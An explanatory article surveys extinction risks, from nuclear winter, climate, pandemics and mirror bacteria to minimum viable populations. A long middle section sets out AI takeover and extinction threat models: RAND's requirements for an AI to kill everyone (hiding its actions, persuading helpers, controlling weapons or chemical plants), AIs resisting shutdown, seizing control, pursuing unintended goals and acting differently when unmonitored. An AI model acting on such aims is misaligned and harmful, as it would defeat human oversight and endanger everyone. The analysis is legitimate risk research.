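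Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, modelled the fires as well as the climate. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* covers a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million in earlier studies, but most of it stayed below about 12 km, and the weather soon removed it. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted no more than five years.

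When Reisner and colleagues instead simulated 5 million tonnes of soot placed 9 to 13 km up, they got about the same cooling as earlier researchers. The two sides therefore agree fairly well on how the climate responds to soot but disagree about how cities burn. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the rival studies, also traces their opposite conclusions to differences in the soot and the type of fire.

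Alan Robock, who worked on the famine study, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation was too short and had too little fuel and too much wind. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds, which can push smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team tested other amounts of fuel and defended the simulation's wind speed and length, but agreed that the effect of clouds needs more research. They also accepted that their model had not produced a firestorm, a fire so intense that it sucks in air from all sides. They think one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. In 1945, Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not.

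*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* studied the same war, and its results fell between the two positions. It combined a model of individual fires with a global model and found that the soot would affect the climate for about four years, compared with eight to 15 in earlier work.

None of this shows what would happen in a war between the United States and Russia, whose weapons are several times more powerful and would set fire to much larger areas. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, used a Canadian climate model, developed independently of the others, to simulate 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over those two countries. More than two-thirds of the soot never reached the highest layer and fell out in the first year. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million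 tonnes more than tripled the average cooling in years six to 15, from 0.17 °C to 0.62 °C. With 12 million tonnes, the world was slightly warmer than normal in the first summer. If larger amounts follow the same pattern, halving the soot from a war would more than halve the lasting damage. But the model became unstable above about 40 million tonnes, so it can't simulate the most extreme case.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, found that uncertainty builds up at every step of the causal chain, and that the least understood steps are the fires and how people would respond. It recommended running several models on identical cases, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming. The review committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how many people would die.

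The committee's largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia and colleagues' largest war. The committee also thinks a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. If soot were proportional to the number of weapons, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes instead of 150 million, and less if many of them hit missile silos instead of cities.

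Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists have usually predicted severe effects and weapons laboratories mild ones. He suspects that the laboratories' findings reflect their interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible. This possible bias is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it doesn't show that their fire simulations are wrong. Outsiders can't easily check them because they lack ready access to the Los Alamos data and code. The predictions of severe cooling also need checking, since they come from a small group of researchers who often reuse the same simulations. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

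### Who would be left after a nuclear winter

Toon notes that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war run from none to everyone on Earth. He thinks hunger and the breakdown of society could together kill a number "approaching the population of the planet". He compares nuclear winter to the asteroid strike 66 million years ago, which similarly darkened the sky and wiped out about 75 percent of known species, though he describes that event as more extreme. The animals that survived it had no stored food, fishing boats or warning.

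Even after the largest war in Xia and colleagues' model, well over a billion people would have enough to eat, though most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. The United States, Russia and China would lose about 99 percent of their food supply and India about 65 percent. Australia would do best, because its spring wheat would grow nearly as well as before or better, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. If the model overestimates the food supply a hundredfold, there would still be enough for 14 million people, nearly three times the number of hunter-gatherers alive 10,000 years ago.

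Other effects of the soot are smaller. It would damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light, but *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) puts the extra skin cancer deaths from a war between India and Pakistan in the thousands, counting the United States, China and Russia. Many of these deaths would come decades after the war.

ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly. But *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a commission of health experts convened by *The Lancet* rated two of the 17 threats it examined as having "extinction potential" by 2100. These were nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons. The commission considered both improbable. The rating for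 nuclear war is hard to reconcile with the famine models unless most of the people who still have food in those models would die of something else, such as disease, violence or the loss of fuel and machinery.

### Climate change

Global warming is much slower than nuclear winter, so people have time to move, change their crops and cut emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects each doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the world by 2.5 to 4 °C. Warming on that scale could kill very large numbers of people through heat, hunger and disease, but it would leave much of the world habitable. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly. MacAskill argues that even after 15 °C of warming, most regions would still be cool enough to grow crops.

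Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) replied that the worst outcomes remain "dangerously unexplored". Researchers have studied warming of 3 °C or more much less than moderate warming, which is more likely. Kemp and colleagues worry more about what heat might set off than about heat alone. They warn that by 2070 about two billion people could live in places as hot on average as the hottest parts of the Sahara today. Those places include parts of two countries with nuclear weapons.

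ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a model in which the low clouds that shade much of the ocean break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, adding 8 °C of warming. By the usual estimates, that much carbon dioxide would already have warmed the world by about 5.5 to 9 °C, so the total would be roughly 14 to 17 °C. Large parts of the tropics would probably become too hot for anyone to survive outdoors in summer. But the level is now about 430 parts per million and rises by about three a year. At that pace it would take nearly 300 years to reach 1,300, so the loss of these clouds is unlikely to cause extinction by 2100 even if the model is right.

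Kemp and colleagues have not identified a way for warming to kill everyone, though Ord and MacAskill have not ruled out every indirect route. The worst cases are neglected, which is a good reason to study them but not evidence that they are likely. The same is true of other environmental damage. Kareiva and Carranza (2018) think civilisation would survive species loss short of something as extreme as losing 90 percent of biodiversity. Some researchers link common industrial chemicals to falling fertility, but ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it premature to call this an extinction threat.

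### Why one epidemic would leave survivors

Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by its *basic reproduction number*, R₀, the average number of people that one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows only if R₀ is above 1. As people recover or die, each new patient meets fewer people who can still catch the disease, and the outbreak shrinks before it has infected everyone. If people mix at random and don't change their behaviour, the share who ever catch it, z, satisfies

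z = 1 − e^(−R₀z).

About 80 percent of people catch a disease with an R₀ of 2, and about 94 percent catch one with an R₀ of 3. The second disease would leave nearly 500 million of today's eight billion people uninfected. If it killed 90 percent of the people it infected, about 1.2 billion people would survive, most of them by recovering from the infection.

High lethality can also slow a disease's spread. Suppose a patient infects one person every two days. A patient who remains infectious for six days infects three people, but one who dies after two days infects only one, and the outbreak doesn't grow. This limit is weaker for diseases that people pass on before they feel ill, such as HIV. Frightened people also stay at home and close borders, which lowers the number each patient infects, but only once they know about the disease.

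Isolated groups are a further obstacle to extinction. If 100 remote communities each had a 90 percent chance of dying out from the disease, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all 100 would be about 1 in 38,000. If each community's chance of dying out were 99 percent, that figure would rise to 37 percent. Their fates would not be fully independent, because the same supply ships may visit many of them. Still, a disease would have to be almost perfectly thorough to kill everyone by itself.

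Engineered disease is more worrying than natural disease because its makers could want it to spread and kill, and might release it in many places or release several diseases at once. Very few people want to do this, but some do. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s, hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. It also tried and failed to use anthrax as a weapon. Advances in biology could let small groups obtain more destructive weapons. Some researchers also worry about diseases that would attack crops instead of people.

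Estimates of the risk from engineered disease differ widely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) call the chance that it would be the main cause of extinction "extremely low", though they don't rule it out. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century, but his figure is for existential catastrophe, not extinction alone, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. His figure is also a personal judgment, since nobody has data on events of this kind.

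### Mirror bacteria

The limits on a single outbreak might not apply to *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. Many biological molecules, like gloves, can be left-handed or right-handed. Proteins in every known organism are built from left-handed parts, and DNA twists to the right. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria also depend on those shapes.

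In 2024 a group of leading biologists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they argued that such microbes would probably escape predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants, creating a danger "of unprecedented scope and scale". Bacteria that could live in soil and water would not die out as people became scarce. Avoiding strangers would offer little protection, and the bacteria might also kill crops.

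Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and the biologists who gave the warning thought it would take at least a decade. How well the bacteria would grow is also uncertain, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. The group judged that the bacteria could probably find enough to live on, but making them to test this would not be safe.

The warning had some effect. Scientists met in Paris in 2025 to discuss where to set limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The main disagreement since then has been about how early in the research to stop. Some chemists fear that broad restrictions would block harmless work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The *Lancet* commission left mirror life out of its ranking because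 it thought the danger could not yet be quantified.

### One disaster after another

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease is more likely to contribute to extinction in combination with other disasters than to cause it alone. A nuclear war that killed 80 percent of today's population would leave 1.6 billion people. If an epidemic then killed 90 percent of them, 160 million would remain. This calculation leaves out the war's effects on the epidemic. Hunger and a shortage of working hospitals would make survivors more vulnerable to infection, but a war that stopped air travel would also slow the spread of disease.

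In modern economies, one failure can cause another in many ways. In NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, the international security scholar Nick Ritchie argues that even a limited nuclear war could set off a worldwide crisis by disrupting food, water, power and finance at once. A country without electricity can't pump water or make fertiliser, and its government may be unable to ration food or enforce a quarantine.

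One disaster could unleash another that people had been preventing. If countries were offsetting global warming by continually spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a war or epidemic could stop the flights. The particles would then fall out within a few years, and the warming they had masked would return abruptly. Seth Baum and colleagues (2013) called this a "double catastrophe". Survivors would face rapid warming when they were least able to adapt.

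Such sequences are hard to model because the data come from functioning societies. Crop models rely on harvests from farms with fertiliser, and epidemic models on populations with doctors and adequate food. If cold cut a harvest to 10 percent of normal and a lack of fertiliser halved what was left, the result would be 5 percent. But a crop that barely grows may need little fertiliser, so multiplying the two losses could exaggerate the damage. No farmer has grown food under both conditions, so researchers have no data to test the estimate. Order and timing matter too. With six kinds of disaster, there are 30 possible sequences of two different kinds, and an epidemic just before a famine may have very different effects from one five years later.

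A second disaster could matter much more than the first, as the example of the 100 remote communities shows. If each has a 10 percent chance of surviving one disaster, at least one will almost certainly survive, since the chance of losing all 100 is only 1 in 38,000. If a second disaster is equally severe and independent of the first, each community's chance of surviving both is 1 percent, and the chance of losing all 100 rises to 37 percent. The risk would be lower if the same communities were well protected against both. Remote islands with their own food might be, but a community that survived the famine by trading with its neighbours would be more exposed to the epidemic.

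## Scenario studies of extinction caused by AI

In that example, the second disaster strikes all 100 communities alike, but an intelligent enemy could concentrate on those that had survived the first. Some researchers have therefore examined whether an AI could plan and carry out humanity's extinction. Others argue that an AI could end the species unintentionally, or that people could lose control of their own survival by handing over too much to machines.

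### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all. They defined extinction as the death of every person and examined whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

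They first supposed that an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear weapons. The explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. This fits the famine models, in which more than a billion people still have food after the largest simulated war.

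The researchers worried more about disease. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of today's eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 percent lethality and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But the AI would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they did not rule it out.

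The third route was to overheat the planet deliberately. The team thought ordinary global warming would not be enough because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of the hypothesis, although the researchers were unsure what an AI would contribute. Somebody would have to run an enormous industry in secret for years. People who discovered it could close the factories, but they could not easily remove the gas already in the air.

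The team concluded that an AI trying to exterminate humanity would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last requirement matters because killing most people would shut down the power stations and data centres that the AI would need to hunt down the survivors. An attacker could make the task easier by combining methods. The report notes that a disease might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

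Vermeer considers extinction by AI immensely difficult but not absurd, and accepts that somebody could build a system with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends measures that would be useful whatever the source of the danger, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics.

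The study gives good reasons to think that killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. Vermeer also claims that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but this is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the team chose three routes that an attacker would have to pursue on purpose.

### Which of RAND's assumptions still hold

According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND judged that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals, though some climate modellers would dispute this. It considers one much more likely if AI made industry many times larger and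 countries built weapons in proportion.

AI's dependence on human maintainers has probably changed least. People still mine the metals, repair the power lines and build most of the machines. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that someone would soon create a robot able to do most kinds of physical work, but said that many problems remained. Millions of robots are already in use, including driverless cars, drones and household machines, and an attacker who took control of them could do great damage. In one of the paper's most serious examples, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach puts about a million people in direct danger, or one in 8,000 of the world's population. Hijacked machines such as delivery drones also could not repair the power stations that an AI would need afterwards.

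The original study also assumed that an AI spreading disease would need either human helpers or very capable robots. That assumption still holds, but it is a weaker safeguard than the need for maintainers, since an AI could pay people to help or trick them into it.

According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. But some AI agents have already acted maliciously without human direction. To cause a loss of control, systems would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities depend mainly on software, which is improving quickly, whereas surviving without people would require mines and robot factories, which take years to build. An AI may therefore be able to deceive people and break into their computers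 long before it can survive without human help. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus about which abilities would lead to a loss of control, so it is hard to say how close current systems are to causing one.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to reduce such risks, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question, because conquerors rarely have to kill everyone. In 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The dead were about 0.013 percent of the population, a share equal to about a million people in today's world. The Observatory argued that once an AI had control, it could kill everyone by any method and over any length of time, and could order some people to kill others. It also saw no reason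 why a machine more intelligent than RAND's researchers would use only the three methods they had considered.

The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was, because a German army had already invaded. But it also illustrates how much easier killing becomes after a surrender. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, with the help of Dutch population records. An AI in charge would also avoid two of RAND's obstacles, because it would no longer need to hide and could wait as long as necessary for robots that could maintain its power stations. It would still need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it.

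Critics object that the Observatory's reply names no concrete route to either control or extinction, and that it changes the question from whether an AI could kill everyone to whether an AI could rule everyone. People who share the Observatory's fears admit the difficulty. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", ABC News reports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

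You can be confident that an expert burglar would get into an ordinary house even if you don't know whether he would pick the lock or force a window. But that confidence comes from a long record of burglaries, and nobody has a record of conflicts between people and more intelligent machines. The lack of a detailed account of how an AI would win is therefore weak evidence of safety, but anyone who claims that an AI would certainly win needs evidence beyond this analogy.

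### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

Part of this dispute comes from using the same words for different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three: biological extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain meaningful influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause one doesn't show that it could cause another. For example, if the Observatory is right about how easily an AI could take control, it has made a case for disempowerment but would need a further argument for extinction.

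Sienicki and Sienicki also break a sudden disaster into stages. A dangerous process has to affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Survival or recovery then has to fail. Each stage needs its own evidence. An AI's high score on a science test, for instance, doesn't show that it can carry out a long plan or that anyone has given it the access it would need.

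They then separate the total risk into two parts. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

If the chance of such a catastrophe is 10 percent and Q is 90 percent, the first part is 1 percent. Adding a 2 percent chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe brings the total to 3 percent, and a study of sudden disasters alone would miss two-thirds of it. These numbers are illustrative, as Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

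They also warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome, because that treats the outcomes as independent. If a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of leading to each of the three, multiplying gives a 73 percent chance of avoiding them all. The actual chance could be anywhere from 70 percent, if no two ever happen together, to 90 percent, if all three always do.

The framework can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is, but it differs from RAND's report on the role of intent. Sienicki and Sienicki think catastrophe doesn't require a conscious or hostile machine, or any intention to harm people. A badly chosen objective could be enough, and a person with harmful aims might do enormous damage using an AI with little autonomy. RAND, by contrast, found extinction implausible in its three scenarios unless somebody was trying to cause it.

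### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone without having extinction as its goal. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default.

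Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers train a system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its motives line by line, and it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar provides energy, yet they now make sweeteners that provide almost none. A very capable AI might similarly pursue goals that its makers never intended and would find strange.

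Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, so the AI would have reason to acquire them. It might keep people alive if they were useful or if it cared about them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. If people tried to resist, the AI would win because it would be better at planning and inventing.

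They think the most likely result is that the AI uses up the Earth's resources and people die as a side effect. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier post by Soares, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". This answers RAND's point about scattered populations. Living on a remote island can protect people from a disease, but it would not help if machines used the whole planet's sunlight, land and water. Humans have driven many species extinct by clearing their habitat, without hunting down each animal.

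The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't express complete certainty. The book's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the title to warning a friend who is about to drink poison. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think it's impossible to give an AI safe goals. Adler's review, which has the same title as the book, explains that they believe people could solve the problem by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, but that the first serious mistake with a superhuman AI might leave nobody alive to try again.

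### Objections to the argument

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. In that last period, weaker systems might cause accidents that frighten governments into halting development, or they might help researchers make stronger systems safe. If the three questions are independent and each has an even chance of going badly, the chance that all three do is 12.5 percent. At 95 percent each, it is 86 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares can be so pessimistic only because they are confident that all three will go badly.

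*Computers Don't Want* (2025) does not doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. However, the argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't depend on AI having feelings. It depends on whether a system keeps finding ways to reach a result when people get in its way, which experiments can test. A route planner, for example, has no desire to arrive anywhere, but it still finds a way round a closed road.

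Another objection is that an AI might need human infrastructure to survive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that superintelligent systems will arrive before robust ones, which can sustain and reproduce themselves without that infrastructure. If a superintelligent system that was not robust caused civilisation to collapse, it would die out and some people would survive. This is RAND's fourth requirement again, and it is persuasive about an AI that acts rashly. One that planned ahead would avoid causing a collapse until it had its own mines and power stations. People would probably build many of those for it, since they would be profitable. The delay would give people more time to discover its aims, but this would help only if they could recognise them.

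An indifferent AI also may not need the Earth. The planet intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving us our share. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a machine with no concern for people has no reason to make even a tiny sacrifice. The Earth is also where it would start, and it might want the nearest resources first. But because the sacrifice would be so small, even a very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related possibility in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, one of the critiques listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. An AI could have some peculiar motives and still reliably obey an instruction not to harm anyone.

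The same list includes *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The complaint in its title has some merit. Bad behavior by a current AI seems to support the theory, but if the AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that it is not yet powerful enough to do otherwise. Researchers can more easily test individual steps of the theory, such as whether training produces unintended goals and whether systems behave differently when there are no signs that they are being monitored. No one can safely test the prediction that a machine far beyond human ability would defeat everyone, which is a reason both to be cautious about building one and to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of the result.

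### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even cruel regimes eventually collapse if they don't meet their people's basic needs.

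AI could end the dependence of companies, states and cultures on people. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a faster competitor that doesn't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. An ideology that destroys its followers normally disappears with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves could outlast the people it harmed. These pressures also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion.

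Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from 100 percent to 2 percent, they would be twice as rich as before, but 98 percent of the economy would serve other purposes. This is relative disempowerment. If their share then fell to 0.1 percent, they would have a tenth of what they started with, which is absolute disempowerment. Machines might then outbid them for land and energy, and some people might be unable to afford food. In one of the paper's simplified models, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers might therefore see little reason to resist until they had lost most of their bargaining power.

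In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, and fear of losing their jobs could lead voters to restrict AI years before it can replace them. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and thinks conflict over AI could stop or reverse the trend.

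The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance but think economic and political pressure would probably overcome it. They offer little evidence that it would do so everywhere, though. Workers and voters have a great deal of power now, and the argument fails if they use it in time. But resistance might not make people safer. Jedlička warns that the expectation of superhuman AI could itself cause major upheaval, and a struggle between countries that wanted to stop it and countries that didn't could lead to war.

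The path from lost influence to extinction is the least developed part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues say extinction could plausibly follow because human life requires substantial resources. But hundreds of millions of farming families grow at least some of their own food, and unemployment alone would not starve them. Machines or their owners would have to take the land or pollute it so badly that nothing grew. People might instead stop having children, a possibility that *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves out to concentrate on killing. At an average of one child per woman, extinction would take centuries.

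## Whether small groups of survivors could last

A disaster that leaves a few thousand people alive may still leave too few to keep the species going. Biologists define a *minimum viable population* as the smallest group with a given chance of surviving for a given time, such as a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations. Published figures for humans range from under 100 people to about 40,000, largely because researchers have asked different questions.

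### Inbreeding and bad luck

Nearly everyone carries some harmful gene variants that do little damage as long as the other copy of the gene works. Relatives often carry the same variants, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies. In a group that takes in no outsiders, everybody eventually becomes related. If the effective population size is N, the group loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation each generation. A group with an effective size of 50 loses 1 percent per generation and about 63 percent over 100 generations, compared with 0.1 percent and about 10 percent for a group with an effective size of 500.

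The geneticist Ian Franklin and the biologist Michael Soulé developed the 50/500 rule in 1980. Livestock breeders had found that animals usually tolerate losing 1 percent of their genetic variation per generation, so an effective size of 50 should prevent serious inbreeding for a while. At 500, new mutations should replace variation about as fast as the group loses it. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues argued that both numbers were too low and proposed 100 and 1,000. If a group's effective size is a third of its head count, the original rule requires about 150 people in the short term and 1,500 in the long term.

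Very small groups can also die out through bad luck. If only six children are born in a generation, the chance that all are the same sex is 1 in 32. With 20 children, it is about 1 in 500,000. The drowning of a fishing crew or the infertility of a few couples could wipe out a hamlet, but would not affect a city's future. These dangers reinforce one another, because an epidemic leaves survivors who are fewer, more closely related and less skilled as a group.

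### Why the published thresholds differ

The lowest figures come from studies of space crews. In 2002 the anthropologist John Moore suggested that about 160 people could sustain a voyage lasting several generations. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year journey in 2018 and found that 98 people were enough if the crew followed strict rules about who could have children and when. Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that a settlement on Mars would need 110 people, based on the work to be done rather than on genetics. But Cameron Smith, who allowed for disasters on board and wanted to preserve the crew's genetic health, recommended 40,000 for a voyage of only 150 years.

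Conservation biologists usually estimate that a species needs thousands of individuals to last. A 2007 review of estimates for 212 species found a median of about 4,200. *The SAFE index* (Clements, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) proposes measuring how threatened a species is by comparing its population with a target of 5,000. Other biologists object that estimates vary too widely, even for a single species, for one number to suit every species.

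A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, simulated human populations and found that the number of people needed to survive depended heavily on the assumptions. With death rates like those of modern Sri Lanka, a group needed about 4,500 people for a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. When the commenter added bad years, with deaths doubling in one year out of 15 and rising tenfold in one out of 150, a group of 5,000 had only about an even chance. But when the population grew by an average of 2 percent a year, about 500 people were enough.

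Growth is probably the most important difference between a starship crew and the survivors of a disaster on Earth. The crew can't expand, so it stays small and vulnerable for the whole journey, whereas survivors with plenty of empty farmland could grow past the dangerously small population sizes within a few generations. However, the crew has working life support and doctors. The commenter's simulation left out inbreeding, and the simulated groups died out under hunter-gatherer death rates unless the commenter adjusted those rates. Real hunter-gatherers did survive, so the model was too harsh in at least that respect.

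### Mammoths and human founders

Rising seas cut off the woolly mammoths of Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, about 10,000 years ago. *Last surviving woolly mammoths were inbred but not doomed to extinction* (2024) reports that the island's population grew from at most eight animals to 200–300 within 20 generations. It lasted another 6,000 years. Novataxa's *Temporal Dynamics of Woolly Mammoth Genome Erosion prior to Extinction* (2024) reports that inbreeding continued to harm the mammoths for thousands of years, while natural selection gradually removed harmful genetic variants. Love Dalén, one of the researchers, says in Smithsonian Magazine's *What Killed the Last Woolly Mammoths?* that the population "was doing OK despite the inbreeding".

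Nobody knows what killed the Wrangel mammoths. On St Paul Island, off Alaska, another isolated herd died out about 5,600 years ago, apparently because its lakes dried up. Both cases suggest that a small population can live with poor genes for a long time and yet remain vulnerable to a change in its surroundings.

A few human groups have also grown from small beginnings. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (Luisa Rodriguez, 2020) cites the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from a population of about 350 people 600 to 800 years ago. They have unusually high rates of some inherited diseases, such as Tay-Sachs, but their population grew by an average of about 1.5 percent a year over 700 years. The 350 is an effective population size, so the actual number of people was larger, and they lived in towns among millions of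 others who grew food and traded with them.

Pitcairn Island in the Pacific is a closer match for isolated survivors. In 1790 mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there with a group of Polynesians, 28 people in all. Murder, accidents and illness killed all but one of the men within about ten years, yet by 1856 there were more than 190 islanders. The mutineers had found the island empty, with carvings and stone tools from earlier Polynesian settlers who had died out or left. Because of survivorship bias, famous cases make small groups look safer than they are.

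### Dividing up 800,000 survivors

If a disease killed 99.99 percent of humanity, 800,000 people would survive. Together they would far exceed every published threshold, but they might be scattered. In the table, they are assumed to be spread evenly over all land outside Antarctica, and a group's effective size is assumed to be a third of its head count. The last column gives the chance that every group dies out if each has a 99 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others.

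| People per group | Number of groups | Distance between neighbours | Compared with the thresholds | Chance of losing every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80,000 | 40 km | Below all of them | Practically zero |
| 100 | 8,000 | 130 km | Close to the smallest space crews, too few for the 50/500 rule | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 800 | 400 km | Enough to limit inbreeding for a while | 1 in 3,100 |
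| 10,000 | 80 | 1,300 km | Above all but the most cautious | 45 percent |
| 100,000 | 8 | 4,100 km | Above all of them | 92 percent |

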